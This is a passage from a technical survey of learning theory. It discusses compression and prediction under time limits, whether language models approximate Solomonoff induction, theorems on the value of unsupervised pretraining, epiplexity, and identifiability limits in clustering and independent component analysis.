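The same problem arises for a learner without labels. Suppose the generator's code and its 256-bit seed together take 10,000 bits. Solomonoff's mixture would then lose at most 10,000 bits in total over a billion symbols of output. If the generator is secure, every efficient predictor does barely better than guessing and loses close to a billion bits.

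Goldberg and colleagues stress in a footnote that this doesn't contradict the success of machine learning. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every small circuit, but a language model can learn English without learning to read encrypted messages. Practical methods aren't known to have such a guarantee or to break standard cryptography.

The theorem shows that a short, fast program for the source isn't enough to explain why a practical method learns it, so any explanation has to add something about the data. Theorists have found guarantees for some restricted classes of rules, but these are much simpler than the networks that engineers train. There is an efficient method for learning a single weighted vote of the inputs. For two layers of such votes, which form a simple neural network, Goldberg and colleagues report that no known method is guaranteed to be meaningfully faster than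 asking for the label of every possible input, which would take 2^100 questions for 100 yes-or-no inputs.

The idea of detecting compressible objects has produced some learning methods that can be run and have guarantees, though so far only for restricted classes. Earlier proofs about certain circuits with few layers implicitly contained a fast test that separates the complete input-output tables of functions these circuits can compute from most random tables. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and others used this test to learn such circuits from inputs the learner chooses, in time that grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the input size. Their approach is still the only one known for this class.

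All of the cryptographic limits are conditional on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. They don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a separate assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

A method that solves 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would disprove the hypothesis, but it would still need 2^100 steps for 10,000 variables. A one-way function only has to resist methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of n, so one-way functions could exist even if the hypothesis is false.

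### The step that fails in the compression argument

Time limits also affect Sutskever's argument for compressing unlabelled data X together with task data Y. The argument relies on the symmetry of information, which says that the shortest program for X and Y together is about as long as the shortest program for X plus the shortest program for Y given X. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't hold in general when the programs' running time is limited.

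Let Y be a secret 256-bit seed and X the million bits that a secure generator produces from it. The table shows the approximate lengths of the shortest programs, excluding the generator's code.

| Output | No time limit | Fast programs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X and Y together | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| X alone | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| Y, given X | almost 0 | about 256 bits |

Without a time limit, a program that has X can try all 2^256 seeds until one reproduces it. A fast program can't, and a short hint about the seed wouldn't help it much. If a 50-bit hint were enough to find the seed quickly, an attacker could find it by trying all 2^50 hints. When guessing the seed is the best possible attack, the hint has to be about as long as the seed. The two parts then add up to 512 bits, although a fast program for both files needs only 256.

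Here X determines Y, and a very short, fast program can produce both files, but no efficient learner can use X to predict Y. The earlier proof of symmetry relies on identifying Y by its position in a list of all the strings that could go with X. Someone with unlimited time could produce that list, but they would have to run an astronomical number of programs.

The order of the data now matters as well. An efficient predictor that sees the seed first needs 256 bits to encode it and can then compute the rest. If the million bits come first, it needs about a million bits to encode them and another 256 for the seed. Goldberg and colleagues use a source like this to show that data can be easy to generate but impossible to predict efficiently one symbol at a time.

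A secret seed is an extreme case, and joint compression may work well for photographs and their labels. But its success would depend on the properties of photographs, because the symmetry of information no longer guarantees it.

### Prediction and block-by-block compression

Hirahara and Nanashima found a version of the link between prediction and compression that does hold under time limits. Goldberg and colleagues describe it for a message of n symbols from some source, split into short blocks whose length is proportional to log n. Each block has a description length, which is shorter the more likely a random fast program is to produce the block when given all the earlier ones. The source is block-compressible if these lengths add up, on average, to no more than the entropy of the source plus the length of a program that samples from it and a small amount per block, also proportional to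 log n.

According to the theorem, an efficient next-symbol predictor with a fixed level of accuracy exists exactly when the source is block-compressible. In the previous example, the source that reveals its seed at the start meets this condition, but the one that reveals it at the end does not, because its entropy is only 256 bits while the description lengths add up to about a million.

To turn compression into prediction, the method runs random programs that can read the earlier blocks. If it has seen 14 symbols of the current block, it discards every program whose output doesn't start with those 14 and uses the remaining outputs to predict the next symbol. Enough programs remain because the block is short, and a program that lists 14 symbols is short too. With a long block, the method would almost never find a match.

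Unlike the result about estimating complexity, this theorem doesn't require cryptography to fail. It covers only the sources that efficient methods can predict. But its guarantee is weak. Halving the permitted error roughly squares the running time, so a billion steps could become 10^18. The permitted error is also per symbol, so small errors can add up over a long message.

The theorem also can't explain why text is predictable. Nobody can practically compute the description lengths for real text, so the best evidence that text is block-compressible is that language models predict it well. Because block-compressibility and predictability are equivalent, it would be circular to then explain the predictability by the compressibility. By the four tests, the theory has a clear goal and a guarantee for a method that could run, but its main assumption is very hard to check except by building a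 good predictor.

Language models fit the framework closely, with each token as a short block, but Goldberg and colleagues write that the known results "do not yet yield guarantees for concrete large language models".

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025) argue for a more direct connection in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They say they proved that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate his method of induction.

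Their proof builds a special set of programs from the language model. For a text x, each program contains a compressed copy of x, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed. The program uses the model to decompress x and then to generate a continuation. Wan and Mei add up the weights of these programs to get a substitute for Solomonoff's prior. Writing M for the original and S for the substitute, they get

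S(x) ≤ M(x)

because S counts only some of the programs that M counts. Lower training loss makes the compressed copies shorter, which raises S towards M. Wan and Mei then show that, for a long text, the next-token probabilities derived from S are nearly the same as the language model's own. If S is close to M, the model's predictions must be close to Solomonoff's.

But they never prove that S is close to M. For example, a program of a few thousand bits can print the first million digits of π, so Solomonoff's mixture, M, soon predicts each digit almost perfectly. If S were a language model that couldn't calculate π and gave each digit a probability of 1/10, it would need 3.3 million bits to encode them. S would still be below M, as the proof requires, but by an enormous factor, and their predictions would be completely different.

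The rest of the proof doesn't depend on how well the model predicts. A program that gave every token the same probability would also have a substitute prior below Solomonoff's, and that prior's predictions would also match the program's. Wan and Mei also build the trained model into the universal machine, so their program lengths leave out its billions of parameters. According to a 2026 paper by critics of the idea, Wan and Mei have since published a version that explicitly assumes the two priors are close. Young also objects that their account, like the standard theory, doesn't include a training set.

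Wan and Mei also tested practical advice they drew from the theory. They recommend choosing a few worked examples for a model's prompt from those on which the model had little confidence in the right answer. Choosing examples this way improved classification of spam, emotions and news, especially for smaller models. The result is useful but only weak evidence for the theory, because the idea that a learner gains most from examples it finds difficult doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior.

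In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried a different approach, training neural networks on sequences generated by universal Turing machines. If the experimenter picks a program's bits at random, each extra bit halves the program's chance of being picked, so short programs produce more of the training data. Li and Teng's analysis of training on a mixture of sources implies that a perfectly trained network would then predict like a Solomonoff mixture limited to the programs the experimenters could run. This is a reasonable way to train a network towards the ideal, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models approximate the ideal, because people don't write text by running random programs.

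### A test on 26 models

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that log loss can't produce Solomonoff's prior on its own. Log loss rewards matching the training distribution, whatever that is, and does not itself favour short programs. They accept that a network may learn algorithms internally. Their theoretical claim is narrow and is consistent with the analysis of Grau-Moya's approach, in which the preference for short programs comes from the data.

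They also report measurements on 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Each model predicted the next digit in sequences generated by a set of 177,591 programs. Zenil and colleagues compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which predicts from how often each symbol has appeared so far. With two symbols, the rule is

P(next is 1) = (number of 1s + ½) / (number of symbols + 1)

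After three 1s and one 0, for example, it gives another 1 a probability of 0.7. The same dominance argument that proves Solomonoff's theorem shows that a mixture that starts with a weight of 0.10 on this rule can never fall more than log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits behind it. All 26 models fell more than 3.32 bits behind the rule.

| Result after 24 symbols | Extra loss compared with the rule |
| --- | --- |
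| Limit for a mixture with weight 0.10 | 3.32 bits |
| Best model | 4.5 bits |
| Median model | 36.5 bits |
| Worst model | 128 bits |

Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit fell 7 to 13 bits behind the rule and then stayed there, as a mixture that gave the rule a smaller starting weight would. Others kept falling further behind. The models also gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce. Zenil and colleagues found no sign that larger models, or models trained further after pretraining, came closer to a mixture weighted by program length.

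These results rule out the mixture with a weight of 0.10, but Solomonoff's theorem allows much smaller weights. If the shortest program for the counting rule were 37 bits long, a Solomonoff mixture could fall 37 bits behind the rule, slightly more than the median model did. In most programming languages, 37 bits is less than five characters of code, so a real universal mixture could easily do worse. The steadily growing losses are stronger evidence against a mixture, because any fixed weight limits the total loss. But 256 symbols are too few to distinguish a loss that will grow forever from one with a high limit.

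The test also used relatively small models, compressed to between 1.9 and 8.5 bits per parameter, which may have made their predictions worse. It therefore doesn't settle how leading models behave. Still, people who claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction need to show it, and these measurements provide little evidence for the claim.

Zenil's group also has a stake in the dispute, because it develops a rival approach. Its Coding Theorem Method runs large numbers of small programs and counts how often each short string appears as output, since a string that short programs can produce should appear often. For longer data, its Block Decomposition Method cuts the data into pieces and combines their scores, adding less for repeated pieces. Both methods run on ordinary computers, but they too are approximations, and their estimates depend on the kind of machine chosen, how long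 the programs may run and how the data is cut. In the worst case, the block method only measures statistical entropy.

Another way to approach the ideal is to ask a language model to write the short program. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 74-byte sequence made mostly of simple number patterns. It takes 592 bits to store directly, and the standard compressor gzip doesn't shorten it. Using a language model's predictions to compress it reduces it to 416 bits, not counting the model, while a program in a small special-purpose language takes 320 bits.

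When Yoran and colleagues asked models to write programs that reproduce short samples of audio, text and DNA, Llama-3.1-405B failed 78% of the time and GPT-4o failed 40% of the time. Current models are much better programmers, so these failure rates are a poor guide to what is possible today. A more lasting concern is that training on random programs may not help much with real data. They also trained small models on up to a million randomly generated programs and their outputs. These models beat the larger ones on new sequences of the same kind, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data. Anyone who trains a network on random programs, as Grau-Moya's group did, has to check for the same problem.

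## When learning from unlabelled data helps with another task

The poor transfer from random programs to real data is one case of a wider problem. Pretraining lowers the loss on one objective, while the model's users care about others. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, contrasted this with supervised learning in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. In supervised learning, Sutskever said, low training error on enough data leads to low test error, which is what people want. Of unsupervised learning, Sutskever said, "I can't even articulate what it is we want." Sutskever did suggest that a program that had passively watched many YouTube videos should then learn to recognise objects more accurately than it could have without them, but said "we haven't achieved it yet."

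Learning from unlabelled data has since helped with other tasks many times. A pretrained language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples. For images, an early success was OpenAI's image GPT in 2020, the next-pixel experiment that Sutskever later cited. The researchers shrank each picture, turned it into a sequence of pixels and trained transformers to predict the next one. They then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its internal values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time, slightly better than one built on features learned from labels. Next-pixel prediction thus produced useful features, but it needed a very large network. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a version with 6.8 billion parameters reached 72.0%, while another model with about 375 million parameters, which learned by comparing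 views of photographs, reached 76.5%.

### A theorem about pretraining

These results show that pretraining can help, but not when it is guaranteed to. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general theorem for the case where a hidden description z connects the input x to its label y. In the bank's records, x could be a borrower's income, age and loan size, z the group the borrower belongs to, and y whether the borrower repays. Once we know z, x gives no further information about y.

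The learner works in two stages. It first fits a model of x and z to m unlabelled examples by minimising log loss. It then keeps that model fixed and uses n labelled examples to choose a predictor of y. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most about

√(C_rep/m) + √(C_pred/n)

C_rep is the complexity of the class of representations, and C_pred is the complexity of the class of predictors built on top of them. Both serve the same purpose as the logarithm of the number of functions in the supervised bound. A learner that uses only the labelled examples has to find the representation and the predictor together, so its bound is about √(C_both/n).

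Suppose the representations have a complexity of one million, the predictors have a complexity of 100, and we have a billion unlabelled examples and 1,000 labelled ones. The bound with pretraining is 0.03 + 0.32 = 0.35. With labels alone it is about 32, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reaching 0.35 with labels alone would take about 8 million labelled examples. More unlabelled data would barely lower the bound with pretraining, because 0.32 of it comes from having only 1,000 labels.

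The theorem holds only if the unlabelled data are "informative" about z. Define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The condition is that every model in the class satisfies

(distance from the truth on x and z together) ≤ κ · (distance from the truth on x alone)

If κ is 5, a model within 0.01 of the truth about borrowers' records must be within 0.05 of the truth about records and groups together. The model may swap the names of two groups, because the predictor can swap them back.

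Ge and colleagues give a simple case where the condition fails. Let x be a list of independent numbers, each drawn from the same bell curve, and let z be a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The distribution of x doesn't depend on the weights, so no amount of unlabelled data can reveal them.

A large κ also increases the amount of unlabelled data needed for pretraining. The full bound multiplies the unlabelled term by 12κ when the loss is at most 1. If κ is 10, the 0.03 in the example becomes 3.8, and getting it back to 0.03 would take about 14 trillion unlabelled examples.

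The comparison with labels alone also has a weakness, because both figures are upper limits on error and a learner's actual error can be much lower. *A Modular Theory of Feature Learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2016) avoids this problem by also proving a lower limit on the error of a learner without pretraining. The proof requires the assumption that the task is hard to learn from the original inputs. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because learned features can never improve the best possible classifier, which could compute them itself. Features only help a learner that has limited data or a limited choice of rules.

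### Whether anyone can check the condition

The informative condition compares a model with the true relation between x and z, and nobody can observe z. Ge and colleagues proved that the condition, or a weaker version that also suffices, holds for three idealised kinds of data. In one, the data form bell-shaped clusters, and most points in each cluster share a label. The proof requires the clusters' centres to be at least 100·√(d·ln K) apart, where d is the number of measurements and K the number of clusters. With 1,000 measurements and ten clusters, that distance is about 4,800, while a typical point lies only about 32 from its own centre. Real groups of borrowers overlap far more than these clusters do.

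McNamara and colleagues split the question into parts and listed a way to check each. A test on unlabelled records can show whether the borrowers fall into clusters. Mathematical analysis can show whether a given method will find those clusters and whether a given classifier can use them. They leave it to a "domain expert" to judge whether the clusters have anything to do with repayment. The borrowers might form four clean groups by region while their chance of default depends on their debts, and the unlabelled records would look the same if it depended on region instead.

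The bank can use labelled examples to test whether pretraining helps, by training one classifier with it and one without, then comparing their errors on held-out loans. But this tests only one task, and the bank can do it only after pretraining. The general theorem's assumptions are much harder to check than those of its supervised counterpart.

### Next-word prediction as sentence completion

A theory of one method can make more specific assumptions. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) asked why learning to predict the next word should help with sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They argued that sorting reviews is close to completing a sentence. If the words "This movie is" come after a favourable review, the next word is more likely to be "good" than "boring". Someone who knew the true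 next-word probabilities could add up those of the favourable words, subtract those of the unfavourable ones, and classify the review as favourable if the result was positive and unfavourable if it was negative.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it with a small loss τ, using no weight larger than B. Let ε be the language model's excess log loss, in nats per word, and suppose the task's texts make up a fraction γ of the training distribution. A linear classifier that uses the model's probabilities then has a loss of at most

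τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

In the worst case, all of the model's excess loss falls on the reviews, where it averages ε/γ. By Pinsker's inequality, the errors in the word probabilities then add up to at most about √(2ε/γ). The weighted sum multiplies each error by at most B, which gives the second term.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the model is no worse on reviews than on other text, so that γ is effectively 1. If words like "good" and "boring" have only 1% of the probability after a review, the weights must be about 100 to give a clear score of 1 or −1. The second term is then 14, which is too large to be useful, because a classifier that always gives a score of 0 has a loss of only 1. Adding the prompt "This movie is" might raise the share of such words to 50%. Weights of 2 would then be enough, and the term would fall to 0.28. The theorem suggests why prompts help. But if reviews are a thousandth of the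 text and all the excess loss falls on them, the term is about 9 even with the prompt.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. A linear classifier given only the model's probabilities for about 30 chosen tokens classified 82.6% of sentences from film reviews correctly, or 85.4% with a prompt. This is good evidence that sentence completion solves much of the task. A classifier that used the network's 768 internal features scored higher, with 87.5% without the prompt and 89.4% with it, and Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully explain this advantage. The theorem also covers only classification, and it depends on ε, which nobody can measure exactly for real text.

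### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning, the method behind image GPT's smaller rival, trains a network on pairs of views of the same photograph, as a JEPA does, and doesn't require it to predict the data in full. The network learns to give the two views similar embeddings, and training avoids collapse by pushing the embeddings of different photographs apart.

In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that features with a low contrastive loss support accurate linear classification. They assumed that the two members of a similar pair are drawn independently from one hidden class, like two separate pictures of dogs. A network that gives such pairs similar embeddings has to group each class together. In practice, the two members are usually altered copies of a single photograph, so the network isn't directly trained to give pictures of different dogs similar embeddings.

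Jeff HaoChen and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by treating every possible view as a point in a graph and linking any two views that could come from the same photograph. Two dogs may share no view, but a chain of overlapping views can still connect them. HaoChen and colleagues showed that a version of the contrastive loss performs spectral clustering, a standard method that divides a graph where the links are weakest. If few links run between dogs and cats, the embeddings separate the two, and a few labels are enough to name them. Ge and colleagues credit this work with explicitly proving that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, though only under conditions on the graph. Those conditions are hard to check because the graph contains every possible crop of every possible photograph.

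A 2022 paper led by Nikunj Saunshi examined the case where views of different photographs never overlap. Suppose a network places three photographs of dogs on one side and three of cats on the other. Swapping the embeddings of one dog and one cat doesn't change the contrastive loss, because each photograph's views still match each other and the six positions are the same. But a linear classifier may no longer be able to separate the dogs from the cats. If trained networks still keep the animals apart, the reason must be the inductive bias of the network and its training method, since the loss is the same for both arrangements.

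### Equal loss, unequal usefulness

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues found the same problem in language models that learn to fill in a missing word. They generated text from artificial grammars, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost to that minimum. For the downstream tasks, a linear classifier used the model's features to identify hidden parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

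| Source of the features | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Same transformer, trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true word probabilities | 3.196 (the minimum) | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The true probabilities have a perfect pretraining loss and do worst on both tasks. This means that much of what makes a trained network useful isn't covered by the theorem about next-word prediction. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, under which these tasks would count as not very natural. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three artificial datasets. OpenAI had already found that larger image GPT networks had better features than smaller ones at equal loss.

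Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness, which they measure by adding up the curvature of the loss in every direction. On a third task, the normally trained transformer had a total curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the one trained to transfer badly had 19.3 and 50.2%. They also prove, for an idealised form of gradient descent, that training drifts towards flatter solutions after the loss has stopped falling. Log loss stays above zero even for a perfect model, so random batches of data keep shifting the parameters, which gradually moves them to flatter parts of the loss surface.

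It is less obvious why a flat solution should be more useful, and Liu and colleagues could prove a connection only for a toy language of balanced brackets. A network can fill in a missing bracket by counting, which takes two units, or by combining many random features. Both solutions have zero loss, but the counting solution is flatter. It also helps with the downstream task of computing how many more brackets of one kind than the other there are in any string. With ten labelled examples, the flattest solution learns that task perfectly with probability at least 99.9%.

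These experiments used simple artificial text, and two of the three rows in the table describe features that nobody would use in practice. Among models trained in the usual way, pretraining loss correlates strongly with downstream performance, as Liu and colleagues accept. Loss is therefore a useful guide, but a theorem based only on loss can't explain why one of two solutions with the same loss transfers better.

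### Epiplexity

If loss doesn't measure how much reusable structure a model has learned, another quantity might. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed one, and motivated it with three apparent paradoxes in classical information theory:

- In the classical theory, deterministic processing can't meaningfully add information. But AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, began with a few short rules and ended with megabytes of learned strategy.
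- The order of the data makes no difference to their total information. But language models predict English text better from left to right than in reverse.
- A model that minimises log loss can at best match the source of its data. But to predict the murderer's name in a detective story, a model has to work out who did it, while the author may simply have chosen the culprit first.

The paradoxes arise because the classical results assume unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues therefore add a time limit T to the two-part message of minimum description length. Let P* be the program that minimises

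length(P) + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

among all programs that run within the limit. The epiplexity of the data X is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected log loss that remains. In the earlier example of a town with 100 wet days in 1,000, the best message used about 10 bits for the model and 469 for the data. Apart from the short code that every model shares, the epiplexity of that record is about 10 bits.

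Repetitive text and random noise have low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts either as well as possible. The output of a secure random-number generator also has almost no epiplexity, because no fast program can distinguish it from random noise.

Cellular automata show how computation can create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models quickly learned to predict perfectly with rule 15 but made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, the loss kept falling throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, since each is a table with eight entries.

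### Reading epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simplest estimate adds up how far the loss on each new token was above the final model's loss on that token:

Σ [log₂(1/P_i(token i)) − log₂(1/P_final(token i))]

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a model trains on 4 billion tokens, its average loss over each successive billion is 4.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.1 bits per token, and its final loss is 3.0. The area is 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.7 billion bits, or about 200 megabytes. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for very repetitive text, because the loss falls almost at once.

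A badly tuned network also learns slowly, which would inflate the area. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the model size and training settings that give the shortest total message. They admit that the estimate isn't rigorous, partly because it relies on the symmetry of information, which fails under time limits. Their more careful method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify that text to someone who has the student. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simple estimate. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

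With equal compute, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small photographs. The photographs contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Text was also highest and images lowest in estimates from published scaling laws for a trillion tokens of each kind of data. This supports LeCun's complaint that most of the effort in modelling raw images goes into unpredictable detail. Converting the images into more abstract tokens raised their epiplexity considerably.

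Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why pretraining on text improves such a wide range of abilities. But text differs from photographs in many other ways. For example, people write about mathematics, programming and medicine, so text often covers a downstream task directly. Comparing a few kinds of data can't separate the effect of this coverage from the effect of the amount of structure.

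In a chess experiment, one model was trained on each game's moves followed by the final board, and another on the same data with the board first. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the two models were equally good at chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the theory, but it may have a simpler explanation. The judging task begins with a written description of a board, and only the board-first model had been trained to predict what follows one.

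### Whether epiplexity predicts transfer

Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity is "a measure of information, not a guarantee" of success on any particular task. A model can learn a lot of structure that a later task doesn't need.

*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) gives an example of this. Each artificial sequence had a long patterned background and a short ending that could contain a relation between two symbols. Dataset A had a rich background but showed the relation in only 10% of sequences. Dataset B had a simpler background and showed it in 95%. A scored higher on a general measure of learned structure in all three runs, but B led to better accuracy on the relation in two of them. But Li's score was essentially the lowest loss the model reached, not the area under its loss curve, so the experiment doesn't test epiplexity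 directly.

Even without the experiment, a score that ignores the task can't always rank the two datasets correctly. A is better for a task that needs the background and B is better for one that needs the relation, but the score ranks them the same way for both tasks. Epiplexity could still be a good guide on average if the tasks people care about tend to share structure with rich data.

There is only weak evidence so far that epiplexity is linked to transfer. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the link "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, although two of them had also worked on the original epiplexity paper. They trained a small model on each of five kinds of text, including web pages, computer code and Wikipedia. Estimated epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven downstream tests (r = 0.88).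 With only five points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in 20.

Su and colleagues also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose data during training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tests, compared with 42.8% using the best earlier selection method and 42.2% with no selection. A smaller model scored 39.5%, practically the same as the earlier method's 39.4%. In another experiment, they rewarded a text generator for producing data with high epiplexity. Further training on its output raised a model's average score on language tests from 73.9 to 76.7, but output from an unrewarded generator raised it to 76.0.

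Epiplexity also doesn't yet provide a new training objective. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that training a representation directly with gradient descent would need a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch, and that neither method of estimating epiplexity naturally gives one. For now, epiplexity is mainly a way to compare datasets, and the models that learn from them still train on objectives such as log loss.

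## Whether the data determine what structure is learned

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, but two models could learn equal amounts of different structure from the same data. The data may give no reason to prefer one over the other. This problem is easiest to see in clustering, which sorts unlabelled items into groups.

### Three requirements that conflict

A clustering method takes the distances between items and returns a division into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three properties that seem reasonable to ask of any such method:

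- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as in a switch from miles to kilometres, doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible division, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if members of one group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart.

No method has all three properties. With three towns, A, B and C, richness means that some distances, say 5, 6 and 7 km, make the method keep all three separate. Other distances make it group A with B and leave C alone, say 1 km between A and B and 4 km from each of them to C. Multiplying this second set by 10 gives 10, 40 and 40 km, and by scale invariance the method must still group A with B. But these distances are all larger than 5, 6 and 7 km, so moving the three separate towns further apart could also produce them. Consistency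 then requires the method to keep all three towns separate, which contradicts grouping A with B. The same argument works for any number of towns and any distances.

Natural methods can satisfy any two of the properties. One method joins towns whenever the distance between them is at most half the largest distance on the map. An online explanation of the proof, *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, shows how a rule of this kind violates consistency. If towns A, B and C are all 1 km apart, the rule keeps them separate. If A and B then move to 2 km apart, with each still 1 km from C, half the largest distance becomes 1 km. The rule now joins both to C, which puts A and B in the same group even though they have moved farther apart.

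Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, blamed the contradiction on the way Kleinberg set up the problem. They proposed axioms for a score that rates any division of the data, instead of axioms for a method that returns a single division. Consistency then requires only that the moves it describes never worsen the original division's score. Another division's score can improve more and overtake it.

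One of their scores divides the longest step needed to connect the members of a group by the shortest distance between groups, so a lower score is better. Suppose six tight clumps of towns lie in a row, with steps of 0.1 km inside each clump and 1 km between neighbouring clumps. Treating each clump as a group scores 0.1, and grouping neighbouring clumps into three pairs scores 1. If the gaps between the pairs widen to 100 km, the six groups still score 0.1, but the three pairs score 0.01. Three groups are now the better description, although Kleinberg's axiom would require the method to keep returning six. The new axioms allow this change, and several natural scores satisfy all of them.

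Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, avoided the contradiction by using methods that return a hierarchy, which can contain both the six clumps and the three pairs. They proved that infinitely many hierarchical methods satisfy versions of all three axioms. They also showed that many of these methods are incompatible with one another, but that all of them find groups that are separated widely enough.

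This suggests that data can determine the most obvious groups but not the finer ones. Ackerman and Ben-David admit that there is no agreed definition of clustering to check a set of axioms against. All of these results also assume that the distances between data points are given. Before the bank can cluster its borrowers, it has to decide how many years of age count as much as $1,000 of income, and unlabelled records can't determine that.

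### Hidden causes and rotations

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for hidden causes instead of groups. Suppose two people talk at once, and each of two microphones records a different weighted sum of their voices. ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

This is impossible if both signals follow bell curves. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent values from the standard bell curve, and define

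t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

This rotates the point (s₁, s₂) by 45 degrees around the origin. The probability density of the original pair is proportional to e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. The new pair (t₁, t₂) therefore has the same distribution, so t₁ and t₂ are also independent. Any recording that is a weighted sum of s₁ and s₂ is also a weighted sum of t₁ and t₂, so no amount of recording can show which pair is the real voices.

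*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that signals with other distributions avoid this problem. Suppose each signal is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. After the rotation, exactly one of the two new signals is 0 at any moment, so they depend on each other, and a program that looks for independent signals can reject them. Theorists call a model identifiable if unlimited data would single out one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the voices.

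But real causes rarely combine as weighted sums. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, whatever the distributions of the causes. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a construction that shows why. Suppose each picture in a collection shows one object, whose brightness and size are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An object with brightness 0.84 and size 0.50 goes through three steps:

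1. Convert each number to the point at the same percentile of a bell curve, which gives 1.0 and 0.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives 0.71 and −0.71.
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives 0.76 and 0.24.

Across the whole collection, the new numbers are also independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, but each one mixes brightness with size. A program could take the new pair, undo the three steps and draw the picture. It would produce the same pictures with the same probabilities as a program that used brightness and size directly, so the two would have the same log loss. Every angle of rotation gives another program with that log loss.

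### A large test of disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers follows one underlying factor, such as brightness or size. In the 2010s, researchers proposed many unsupervised methods for learning such representations. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can do this without inductive biases in both the models and the data. They showed that for any set of independent factors, another set fits the data equally well, but each of its factors depends on all the original ones.

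Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The true factors behind each picture were known, so they could measure how well each model had separated them. The methods enforced the statistical properties they were designed to encourage, but the random starting weights and training settings affected the separation more than the choice of method did. They found no way to identify the good models reliably without labels. Models that separated the factors better also didn't seem to need fewer labelled examples for downstream tasks.

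The theorem alone doesn't rule out success in practice, because a network could happen to learn the factors that people care about. The experiments show that the methods of the time did not do so reliably. They also weaken the case for disentanglement, since one of its main attractions was that it would make later tasks easier to learn.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

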